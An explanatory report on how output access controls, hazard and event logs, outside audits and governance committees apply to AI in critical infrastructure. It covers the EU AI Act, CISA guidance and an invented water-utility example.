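# Third-party audits, output access controls, hazard logs and governance committees for high-impact AI: how they work and what the evidence shows

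## The four measures and the AI uses they are meant for

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that supply services a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals and transport networks. The companies and public bodies that run these systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, find failing equipment, advise staff and sometimes control machinery. A use of AI counts as high-impact when a wrong or misused output can cause death, serious injury, large-scale damage or the loss of an essential service. Because the label applies to the use rather than the software, the same forecasting model may be high-impact at a dam but not at a car park.

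Proposals for high-impact uses of AI often include four control measures. Operators can restrict who or what receives the system's outputs, keep hazard logs, bring in outside auditors, and give a committee drawn from several departments the power to approve, limit or stop the system's use. Engineers, accountants and safety regulators used versions of all four long before these measures were applied to AI, and much of the evidence about their effects comes from those older settings.

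### How far an output is from the equipment

Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and breakers. The September 2026 draft of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts building automation and transport systems as OT, and adds water and wastewater to the sectors it introduces.

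Engineers commonly sort these systems with the Purdue model, whose levels run from sensors and motors at the bottom to the office network at the top. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, that places AI uses on these levels.

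| Level | What sits there | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control software and operators' screens for one process | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to operators |
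| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that store and manage data for the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Office and corporate networks | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; joint analysis of plant and office data |

A weekly demand forecast for planners sits at Level 4. If it is wrong, the planners have days to notice, and several people must act on the error before it affects physical equipment. Advice to a control-room operator sits at Levels 2 and 3. The software reads plant data and displays a recommendation, which the operator may have minutes to accept or reject. Direct control happens at Level 1, where a controller containing a model can move a Level 0 device, such as a valve, without anyone intervening. CISA similarly distinguishes passive systems, whose recommendations can go through an ordinary change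 process, from active ones, where problems can escalate before operators know about them.

The guidance's own Level 1 examples are modest. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a NIST concept note (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), includes more ambitious uses. It lists plant monitors and diagnostic assistants, but also autonomous robots and vehicles, and agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own.

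The less directly an AI system controls equipment, the more time people have to catch an error before it causes harm. The harm can still be serious, since a bad forecast can leave a hospital short of oxygen. The time available determines which measures can help; a log, for example, can't stop a valve that has already opened.

### What each measure does

An output access restriction limits who may see a model's outputs, how much detail they see, or which outputs may move equipment without a person's approval. It is the only one of the four measures that can block a wrong output during operation, before it reaches a machine and has a physical effect. It can also keep correct outputs, such as a ranking of the weakest substations in a grid, from people who should not see them.

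Logging covers two records that people often confuse. One is the hazard log, which lists every identified hazard with its assessed risk, its controls, the people responsible and its current status. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a dosing pump stuck open, which could poison a customer. The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), calls for the log to cover accidents that "could conceivably happen" as well as those that have. Staff open the log at the start of a project and keep it for the system's whole life, closing entries but never deleting them. Each control has its own owner, because a design change, a training course and an operating rule are usually the work of different people. The log is meant to keep a known danger from being forgotten because the person who knew about it left or nobody finished the fix.

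An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what an AI system received, produced and did. People consult it later to find out what happened or whether staff followed a rule. Without it, an error may leave no trace that anyone can learn from. Most of the hazard log should be written before the AI is switched on and may change little in a quiet year, while the event log starts empty and may grow to millions of lines over the same period. MOD tells staff to update the hazard log whenever a relevant incident occurs, and many incidents first show up in an event log.

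In a third-party audit, an outside body checks claims about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria before launch, at intervals or after an incident. The aim is to find faults that insiders are badly placed to catch because they built the system, share its assumptions or would lose by reporting the problem. How much an auditor can find depends on access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access, where the auditor sends in inputs and sees outputs, from white-box access, which also opens up the model's internal workings. They also warn that a conclusion that was right at the time of the audit may mislead within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it or its users' behaviour changes. They are writing about the companies that build the most capable models, but the warning applies just as well to a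 deployer (an organisation that uses AI in its own operations) whose provider (the company that developed or sold the system) sends out regular updates.

A governance committee needs the power to refuse an AI use before launch, narrow it during operation or withdraw it after something goes wrong. It is meant for cases where a use continues because one department benefits and nobody else has the authority to stop it. CISA wants the governance structure to include senior leaders, specialists in OT, IT and AI, and cybersecurity staff, with vendors where necessary.

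### Audit, evaluation, inspection and certification

Writers on AI use "audit" for several activities that testing and certification professionals treat as distinct. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. Someone must define those requirements before the audit starts. In an inspection, the inspector checks whether the object meets detailed requirements or, if the requirements are general, uses professional judgement. ISO's web page for lay readers, also titled *Conformity assessment*, gives the regular check of a fire extinguisher as an example of an inspection.

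Certification comes after auditing. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) describes a process in which tests, inspections and audits supply evidence, someone uses that evidence to decide whether the object meets the requirements, and a statement that it does can follow. The whole process is called conformity assessment. A statement issued by a third party is a certificate, and accreditation is the check on the certifier. A certificate covers only what its standard covers. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot might meet an electrical standard that covers only its cord, and the buyer would still know nothing about the heating element.

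The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that certifications of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

Evaluation is the AI field's own term, which Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes it as the assessment run on the model during an audit. An evaluation might show that a model recommended a dangerous dose in 3 of 1,000 simulated cases. The auditor then has to check whether the criteria allow 3 such cases, whether the simulations resemble the plant, and whether the tested model is the one used on site.

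Sources define "audit" differently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reports that ISO standards reserve "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products, although the ISO/IEC vocabulary lists products among the things one can audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses "audit" for a check on the technology and "assurance" for that check combined with a check on the process. CDEI (2021), the UK government's data-ethics centre, noted that people also use "audit" for an open-ended inquiry into how a system works, with no set of standards to compare it against.

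The meaning of "third-party" also varies. ISO/IEC requires a third party to be independent of the provider and to have no interest as a user. A consultant who performs a company's internal audit under its control is therefore still a first party, and a regulator acting for consumers is a second party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is stricter and excludes any auditor the audited organisation hires. *AI auditing* (2024) has a looser test for audits in general, and accepts a team inside the same company if it is separate enough from the engineers. In the plain sense, a third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body outside the organisation. This definition does not specify who pays the auditor, which turns out to matter a great deal.

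### An invented example: Eastmere Water

Eastmere Water is an invented utility that supplies 200,000 people from one treatment works. Its AI system, bought from a vendor, reads the flow, cloudiness and chlorine level of the water and recommends a chlorine dose every ten minutes. An operator in the control room accepts or rejects the advice, and a conventional controller then sets the pump. In the Purdue model, the advice appears at Level 2, the controller is at Level 1 and the pump is at Level 0. The water becomes unsafe to drink if the chlorine dose is too low to kill germs or if it is too high.

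Eastmere restricts outputs in two ways. The AI system has no connection that would let it command the pump, and the controller refuges any dose outside a fixed band, whoever asks for it. One entry in the hazard log describes the chlorine sensor's readings drifting low, which leads the system to recommend too much chlorine. The controls against this are the fixed band, the operator's approval and a second sensor. The maintenance manager is responsible for the second sensor, and the entry is still open because nobody has fitted that sensor.

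The event log records the sensor reading, the recommended dose, the operator's acceptance and the pump setting at 03:10 on a particular night. An outside auditor compares a month of these records with the hazard log and finds that night-shift operators accepted nearly every recommendation within seconds, so the approval step was mostly a formality. The governance committee then suspends night-time use until the second sensor is installed.

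Each measure is weaker without the others. Without an event log, the auditor must rely on what operators remember. Without a hazard log, the auditor can see that the fixed band exists but not which danger it should contain, or which dangers have no control. If there is no auditor, the committee hears about the system only from the people who run it. If there is no committee, the auditor's report goes to a manager who may prefer not to act. MOD's procedure links some of these measures by having the project safety committee regularly review the hazard log's outstanding issues and by allowing the safety auditor to inspect the log. Only the fixed band would keep working if nobody read the logs, audited the system or held meetings, though somebody would still have needed to know where to set it.

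### What each kind of evidence can show

If Eastmere went ten years without a dosing accident, nobody could tell which of the four measures had prevented one, or whether any had. Serious accidents are too rare for researchers to find out by comparing accident rates at many sites with and without a measure. Suppose a plant has an average of one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, and a measure halves that rate. If a study followed 200 plants with the measure and 200 without it for five years, the expected number of accidents would be 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second. Detecting the difference with the usual statistical confidence would take nearly 50,000 plant-years in each group.

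So researchers rely on substitutes, which show different things. Laws and official guidance establish what an organisation must or should do, but they are not evidence that anyone does it or that it helps. Some are not binding, and CISA describes every action in its guidance as voluntary. Engineering analysis can prove that a design has a certain property as long as its assumptions hold. For example, it can prove that a pump controller with no inbound connection cannot receive commands from the AI system, but it cannot rule out a contractor plugging in a laptop.

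Experiments are the best evidence of cause, because random assignment makes the groups alike in everything but the measure. However, they usually record outcomes short of harm, such as an honest report or a caught error, in one setting over a short time. Compliance records show what happens when a rule applies to thousands of organisations over many years, but a rise in recorded violations can mean worse conduct or better inspectors, and there is seldom a comparison group that was exempt from the rule.

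Surveys can establish how common a measure is and what people think of it, but a committee that meets monthly and has never blocked anything may look the same on a questionnaire as one that has. Case reports give the most detail about how a measure works or fails, because investigators can trace how a control failed and check whether the logs were good enough to reconstruct the event. However, these reports start from a failure, so they leave out the accidents that a measure prevented. There could be ten reports of useless logs even if logs work nearly everywhere.

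There is little evidence on AI itself. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of audits that look at AI systems as integrated wholes, found that over 66% of the audits in its corpus were concepts or proposals, which provide no results, and that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. The stronger evidence comes mostly from other fields, and its mechanisms are more likely to apply to AI than its numbers are. An auditor who depends on the client for the next contract faces much the same temptation to be lenient whether inspecting a chimney or an AI model, but a model, unlike a chimney, can behave differently after a software update.

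## What laws, standards and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding rules for some uses of AI in infrastructure, but they do not apply until December 2027. Operators elsewhere mostly have only voluntary guidance. In the United States, new state laws on outside audits cover companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, rather than infrastructure operators.

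### Which infrastructure uses the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act puts duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk either because it performs a safety role in a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices, or because its use is listed in Annex III. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the second point of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These are included because their failure may endanger life and health on a large scale, according to Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

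Using an AI system in a waterworks makes it high-risk only if the system is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, redefines that term. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems that only optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate work do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the intended purpose, according to the recitals of the Council's version of the same law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

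A clear case, from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, is an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The Commission has published draft guidelines on harder cases. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the guidelines' test a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

If Eastmere Water were in the EU, its dosing software could count as high-risk even if the vendor marketed it as an optimisation tool for saving chlorine, because a bad dose can make people ill. The vendor could argue that the controller's fixed band blocks any dangerous dose, so a failure of the AI alone would endanger nobody. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this. If one did, Eastmere's own safeguard would take the software out of the high-risk class, and the legal duty to keep its logs would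 no longer apply.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule. These are the dates that matter for infrastructure:

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
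| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including safety components of infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products; matching requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The table lists machinery separately because the amendment moved it to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for AI to the EU's machinery regulation. An industrial robot with an AI safety component will therefore fall under machinery law, though the requirements should be much the same.

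A larger exception covers systems already on the market before the starting date, which become subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system qualifies if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. A vendor that lawfully sells one AI pressure monitor to a gas network in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical monitors for years without meeting the new requirements, and the networks that buy them are also exempt from the deployer's duties. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030.

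The exemption suits equipment that stays in service for decades, since operators would otherwise have to remove working devices. But it gives vendors a reason to get products to market before December 2027 and to avoid significant redesigns afterwards, including ones that would make the product safer. Frequent software updates may limit this effect if authorities treat larger updates as design changes.

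### Event logs

The Act is most specific about logging. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

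The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, such as a dosing adviser or a grid controller, the provider has to work out which events are relevant to the three purposes. A provider that knows little about waterworks may leave out something an investigator would need, such as whether the operator saw the recommendation before accepting it.

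Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. *Article 19*, on Mishcon de Reya's site, sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. If Eastmere's vendor runs the software in its own cloud, the vendor may control nearly all the log, and Eastmere will have only what the contract entitles it to download.

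Six months is also short for harm that develops slowly. If slightly wrong dosing corrodes pipes over two years, the utility could lawfully have deleted the early records before anyone notices the damage, unless the "purpose" test required it to keep them longer. The Act does not specify how to apply that test.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, the first part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European standards committee CEN, deals only with logging. Under the draft, a provider derives its logging requirements from the characteristics of the hazardous situations it has identified. If any of the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for people to identify the harm and trace its cause. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to log.

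The draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen. At Eastmere, that would cover a chlorine reading that should have arrived at 03:10 and did not, which a log of received data would miss. The draft's examples of loggable changes include sensor values, alarm states, the accuracy of predictions, security status and data quality. The aim is traceability, meaning that an authority or the provider can verify from the logs that the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This is narrower than explaining an accident, because a system can meet both conditions and still contribute to one.

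The draft also has a gap in what it counts as harm, because it includes disruption of critical infrastructure only if that disruption can injure people, damage their health or interfere with their fundamental rights. A blackout would often meet that condition, but damage to a generator that the grid could do without might not.

None of this is in force. CEN put the draft out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties start for Annex III uses. The standard would have legal effect only if the EU cited it in its Official Journal. Authorities would then presume that a product built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. It is still marked as not harmonised.

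The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is further along than the European draft and is listed as a final draft. It describes common logging capabilities and requirements and an information model for the records, and is meant to be used alongside a risk management system. The European draft cites its content as part of the draft's own requirements and connects its general methods to the purposes in Article 12.

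AI agents carry out tasks over many steps. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that when an agent changes software, the record shows the new code but not which model made it, which tools the agent used or whether a person reviewed the result. They write that no widely adopted standard yet covers these details. Both work for JFrog, a software company, and are proposing their own format, so they have an interest in finding a gap. The gap would still matter at any plant where an agent edits control software.

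In their 2025 joint guidance, CISA and its partner agencies recommend giving the AI an identity in the logs that is distinct from those of ordinary machines and users, so that a reader can tell which actions were the AI's. They also recommend keeping an inventory of all AI components and anything that relies on them, and logging their inputs and outputs. In their example, a system with read-only access to plant data predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The operator keeps a time-stamped record of all the system's inputs and outputs, and a separate algorithm looks for unusual predictions.

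CISA acknowledges that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce even where regulations require one. It also notes that current international AI standards are largely designed for office IT. The European logging draft is not specific to any sector, so it doesn't change that.

### Hazard logs

The AI Act does not use the term "hazard log", but Article 9 comes closest to requiring one. It requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them and continue this process throughout the system's life. A provider that does this properly will end up with something like a hazard log, but the log will reflect only what the provider knows. For example, the provider knows how its model behaves when a sensor drifts, but probably doesn't know that Eastmere never fitted the second sensor.

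CISA's joint guidance for operators says that adding AI to a plant always creates new ways for the whole system to fail. Operators should include these in their existing safety procedures and incident plans, along with ways to bypass or replace the AI. If a plant already keeps a hazard log, that is the natural place to record them. The guidance does not prescribe a format or suggest how often to review the entries.

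Under the European draft, the hazardous situations that a provider has identified would determine which events the system records and for how long. A hazard that nobody thought of could therefore be missing from both the list of risks and the record that might have revealed it. Continual reassessment should catch some of these omissions if operators tell the provider about near misses.

### Who assesses infrastructure AI

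A high-risk system must be shown to meet the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. For some products, this is the job of a notified body, a private organisation authorised under EU law to carry out conformity assessments. For the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include safety components of critical infrastructure, the European Commission's *Article 43* instead prescribes internal control, a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The 2026 amendment replaced the paragraph on products but did not change the one on these systems.

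The provider assesses itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it first verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the essential requirements, and verifies its design and development process. A careful company may learn a lot from this, but in ISO/IEC's terms it is a first-party assessment, because the company that wants to sell the product also decides whether it passes.

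The notification system reflects the same assumption. The European Union added an annex of codes that specify which types of AI a notified body may assess. The codes cover AI in regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, but not critical infrastructure under Annex III, so a testing firm that wanted to certify waterworks AI under the Act would have no category to apply for.

Eastmere therefore relies on the vendor's own declaration and supporting documents for assurance that the software complies with the Act. If an upgrade substantially modifies the software, a new assessment is required, which the provider again carries out itself. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so a broad description of future learning could exempt many changes from reassessment.

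Outside scrutiny can still come later, when national market surveillance authorities investigate a system already on sale. The amendment gives the EU's central AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but national authorities remain responsible for infrastructure uses. Each country will therefore need staff who understand both AI and infrastructure such as gas networks. A utility that wants an independent examination before it installs a system will have to require one in the contract.

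An exception applies to infrastructure AI that is also part of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment. Its provider follows the procedure in the product law, which may involve a notified body. The amendment clarifies that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component.

Under Article 43, the Commission can change the rule for infrastructure without new legislation, by bringing points 2 to 8 into the notified-body procedure. It must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Examining how well internal control works would be a good test of self-assessment, but it can't be done until providers start assessing themselves.

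The joint guidance sets no stricter standard of independence than the Act does. CISA recommends regular audits and compliance testing as part of AI governance. Operators can carry out security audits and risk assessments themselves or obtain proof that the vendor has done so, which means they could follow this advice without an outsider examining the system. The agencies also warn that AI decisions are hard to trace, which complicates regulatory audits, and that AI may not meet the rigorous safety standards used in infrastructure.

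The guidance is more useful on what to demand from vendors. It advises operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose a product's AI features and where the models run, and to find out whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. It also advises that vendors tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These terms would give a later auditor information to use, though a small utility may have little power to insist on them.

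### Restricting outputs and requiring approval

The AI Act has no general rule on who may see a high-risk system's outputs or which outputs may move equipment. Article 26, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for using the system, so their duties depend heavily on what the provider wrote.

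Here the voluntary guidance goes much further than the binding law. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data to the AI, and the AI has no standing connection back. When data has to reach the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and an audited staging buffer, an intermediate store where staff can check what passes through. At a waterworks, for example, a server in the plant would copy flow and chlorine readings to the buffer every few minutes, and a forecasting model in the office network would read them there, so an attacker who took over the model would have no open connection to the pumps.

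This arrangement suits forecasting and maintenance advice, but not a system that must adjust a process every second, because that system's output has to reach the equipment. For those cases, the agencies advise limiting active control without a person involved. Where AI does update control logic, they suggest building in points at which a person can intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

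Operators should also set thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control. This is safe only if staff can still run the plant without the AI. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and recommends training people to check the AI's outputs against other sources, including instruments and their own senses.

The guidance gives no figures for any of this, including how long an operator should have to consider a recommendation and how many bad outputs should trigger the switch to manual control. A single document for dams, power grids and traffic systems could hardly set such figures, but their absence leaves room for operators to approve recommendations without considering them. Eastmere's night operators accepted nearly every dose within seconds, though a diagram of the plant would still have shown a human in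 the loop.

### Committees and the power to stop

Neither the AI Act nor the joint guidance requires an infrastructure operator to have a governance committee with a veto. CISA wants the governance structure to include senior leaders, among them the chief executive and the head of information security. Everyone involved should know their responsibilities, partly to avoid disputes over liability after an incident. The agencies also recommend that vendors, governance boards and operators meet regularly to review the AI's performance. They do not say whether the board can overrule a department that wants to keep the system running.

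Under the European Commission's text of Article 26 of the Act, a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and report any serious incident immediately. The Act does not say who must make the decision to suspend use. From December 2027, a European Eastmere would therefore have to stop using such a system, but it could leave that decision to a committee, a plant manager or whoever was on shift. A good committee would help to settle in advance what counts as "reason to think".

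American operators face fewer duties of this kind, although federal agencies have had to set up AI governance boards. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) is one of the few state laws aimed at AI in infrastructure. When a critical AI system fully or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's, but the law does not require an outside audit of it.

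NIST's own profile for critical infrastructure may eventually make such policies more concrete. In 2026 it was still a concept note, by Sheh and Stanley, which operators cannot yet use as a set of requirements. The profile builds on NIST's voluntary framework, so the finished version would bind an operator only if a law, regulator or contract required the operator to follow it.

### Outside audits for model developers

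Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. The law also covers the auditor's access, record retention, publication and penalties. California's laws of September 2026 concern the auditors and include provisions on verification organisations and a registry. The White House accord of autumn 2026 also contains terms on assessment, but it is not a statute.

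Mandatory outside audits are arriving sooner for model developers than for operators of hazardous plants. In 2028, Illinois will require an outside auditor for a company whose chatbot has never controlled industrial equipment, while the maker of an AI safety component for a European gas network will normally assess its own product. This order would be wrong if the aim were to audit the systems whose errors are most directly dangerous.

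Audits are becoming compulsory for frontier models but not for AI used in hazardous plants. There are reasons to start with frontier models. A few of them serve a very large number of users, so one audit can cover risks that spread widely. Hazardous plants also already have inspectors, under safety laws much older than modern AI. But an inspector who checks pressure vessels may have no mandate to examine the model that recommends their settings, and an audit of a general-purpose model won't show how it behaves with Eastmere's sensors.

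One objection to compulsory audits is that the AI auditing profession hardly exists yet. The UK's lack of accredited certifications in AI assurance suggests this is partly true. The European Union gave delays in setting up national conformity assessment as one reason for amending the AI Act. If a law requires more audits than competent people can perform, companies will buy quick ones from whoever is available, and the reports may reassure people more than they should.

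One argument for requiring audits before there are enough AI auditors is that few firms will train them until somebody has to hire them. A duty that begins in 2028 gives these firms a market and some time to prepare. The European Union also lets notified bodies that already assess regulated products assess the AI in them, provided that their independence and competence have been checked. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. They know how to run an assessment and how their products fail, but they may know much less about machine learning.

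The shortage of auditors is a better reason to phase audits in than to do without them. Legislators could start with the uses that can cause the most harm, such as AI that can operate equipment in a chemical works or a power grid, and extend the requirement as more auditors qualify. More auditors would not settle who should choose and pay them, for which there are several competing proposals.

### Duties on paper

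No provider has yet had to complete a self-assessment of infrastructure AI under the Act, so there is no record of how many systems fail or how many bad systems pass. The Act's text cites no experiment to support the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Six months may be ample for a traffic controller but too short to help investigate slow damage to a water network.

An organization can comply with a rule without achieving its purpose. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the records. A utility could use such a system and keep its logs for years without anyone reading them.

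## How hazard logs and event logs are built and what they can prove

What a log can prove depends on how it is built. A hazard log can show that a utility knew about a danger and who had agreed to deal with it, but not that the utility thought of every danger. An event log can show what the software recommended at a given time, provided the entry recorded the right details and nobody changed them afterwards. Most of these limits are deductions from the logs' design, and measurements exist for only a few points, mainly the speed and accuracy of checks for tampering.

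### From hazard to closed entry

MOD's procedure has nine steps. Staff identify a hazard, work out the accident sequence (the chain of events through which it could hurt someone) and evaluate the risk of that sequence. They record the agreed controls, give each control an owner, and check whether earlier entries involve the same hazard or sequence. They can then resolve the entry, citing their evidence. Finally, they manage the remaining hazards, record new ones, and produce reports for the people who oversee the project.

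Staff agree on the severity and probability categories, and on a scheme that combines them into risk classes, before they enter any hazards in the log. Otherwise, a team that disliked a result could adjust the scale to change it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. In the UK, it should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that an organisation may stop reducing a risk when the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The MOD treats an ALARP judgement as provisional until staff confirm that every control is finished, and allows equipment into service before then only in exceptional military cases.

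A log therefore needs to distinguish controls already in place from those only promised. ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a summary in the ministry's online guidance on safety, describes a status field that shows whether an entry is new, awaiting confirmation of its controls or ALARP. Closed entries stay in the log, so when a hazard no longer seems relevant, staff mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and give the reason, which later readers can check still holds. Only the administrator can edit the log, and a journal records the changes.

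MOD warns that staff who define hazards badly at the start will find the log hard to reorganise later, because they must preserve a trail of every change. For example, "AI recommends wrong dose" would be a poor entry for Eastmere. Too much chlorine and too little have different causes and controls, so staff might be ready to close one half of the entry but not the other.

### One entry at Eastmere

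Here is how Eastmere might write up its drifting chlorine sensor. All the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry H-07 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Chlorine sensor reads low, so the AI system recommends too much chlorine |
| Accident sequence | Operator accepts the advice, the pump overdoses, customers drink the water |
| Severity | Critical: many people could fall ill |
| Highest tolerable frequency | Once in 1,000 years |
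| Controls in place (owner) | Fixed band in the controller (control engineer); operator's approval (operations manager) |
| Control planned (owner) | Second sensor, with an alarm if the two disagree (maintenance manager) |
| Residual risk | Once in 500 years now; once in 10,000 years with the second sensor |
| Status | Open |

The residual risk is the frequency of the fault multiplied by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose the sensor drifts far enough to cause dangerous advice once a year, the operator misses one case in 10, and the fixed band fails to stop one in 50, perhaps because someone widened it during maintenance. The expected frequency is 1 × 1/10 × 1/50 a year, or one overdose in 500 years. That is too often, so the entry stays open until the second sensor is in place.

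The calculation assumes that the controls fail independently, which is doubtful here. The operator sees the same faulty reading that the AI system uses, so a high dose looks right to the operator. After the auditor shows that night-shift approval is mostly a formality, the safety team stops counting it as a control. The table shows how the entry changes from that point, with each frequency calculated as if night-shift conditions applied all year.

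| Stage | Dangerous advice per year | Chance that each control fails | Expected overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the audit | 1 | Band 1/50 | Once in 50 years |
| Second sensor fitted, entry closed | 1 | Band 1/50, second sensor 1/20 | Once in 1,000 years |
| Model updated, entry reopened | 4 | Band 1/50, second sensor 1/20 | Once in 250 years |
| Limit on sudden dose increases added | 4 | Band 1/50, second sensor 1/20, limit 1/10 | Once in 2,500 years |

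The entry reopens when the vendor replaces model version 4.1 with version 4.2. An engineer replays a year of stored readings with an artificial drift added and finds the new version reacts to smaller drifts, which happen four times a year. Eastmere goes back to version 4.1 while the control engineer adds a limit on how fast the dose can rise. Even the last figure in the table is optimistic, because the band and the new limit run in the same controller and one fault could disable both.

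If Eastmere had deleted the entry when it closed, the engineer might not have thought to test the new version for drift. But the log only helps if someone knows the model has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that vendors may update a model without notice, so a deployer can't assume it is still running the version it assessed. Eastmere could set its event log to raise an alert and reopen every entry that depends on the model whenever the version number changes.

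### Why AI hazards are hard to list and rate

Hazard analysis was difficult long before AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that the software checks used for modern aircraft have never let through a fault that caused an accident. They trace the failures that did occur to earlier steps, where engineers decide what the system must do to be safe. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, the same kind of weakness that Eastmere had with its single chlorine sensor.

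A model that learns from data can also fail in ways that no specification describes. Engineers can test it from outside or have people attack it, but Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give "very low confidence". They recommend adding a guard, a simpler component that engineers understand well and that checks the model's output. The guard can be simpler because, for example, checking a dose is easier than choosing one.

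Eastmere's fixed band is a guard of this kind, and it works against errors nobody predicted. The hazard log can therefore include an entry for "dose too high, cause unknown", with the band as its control. But the band cannot catch a dose that is inside the limits and still wrong for that day's water.

Likelihoods are even harder to estimate. An engineer can estimate a valve's failure rate from the records of thousands of similar valves. Finding such probabilities for AI-based systems is an open problem, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

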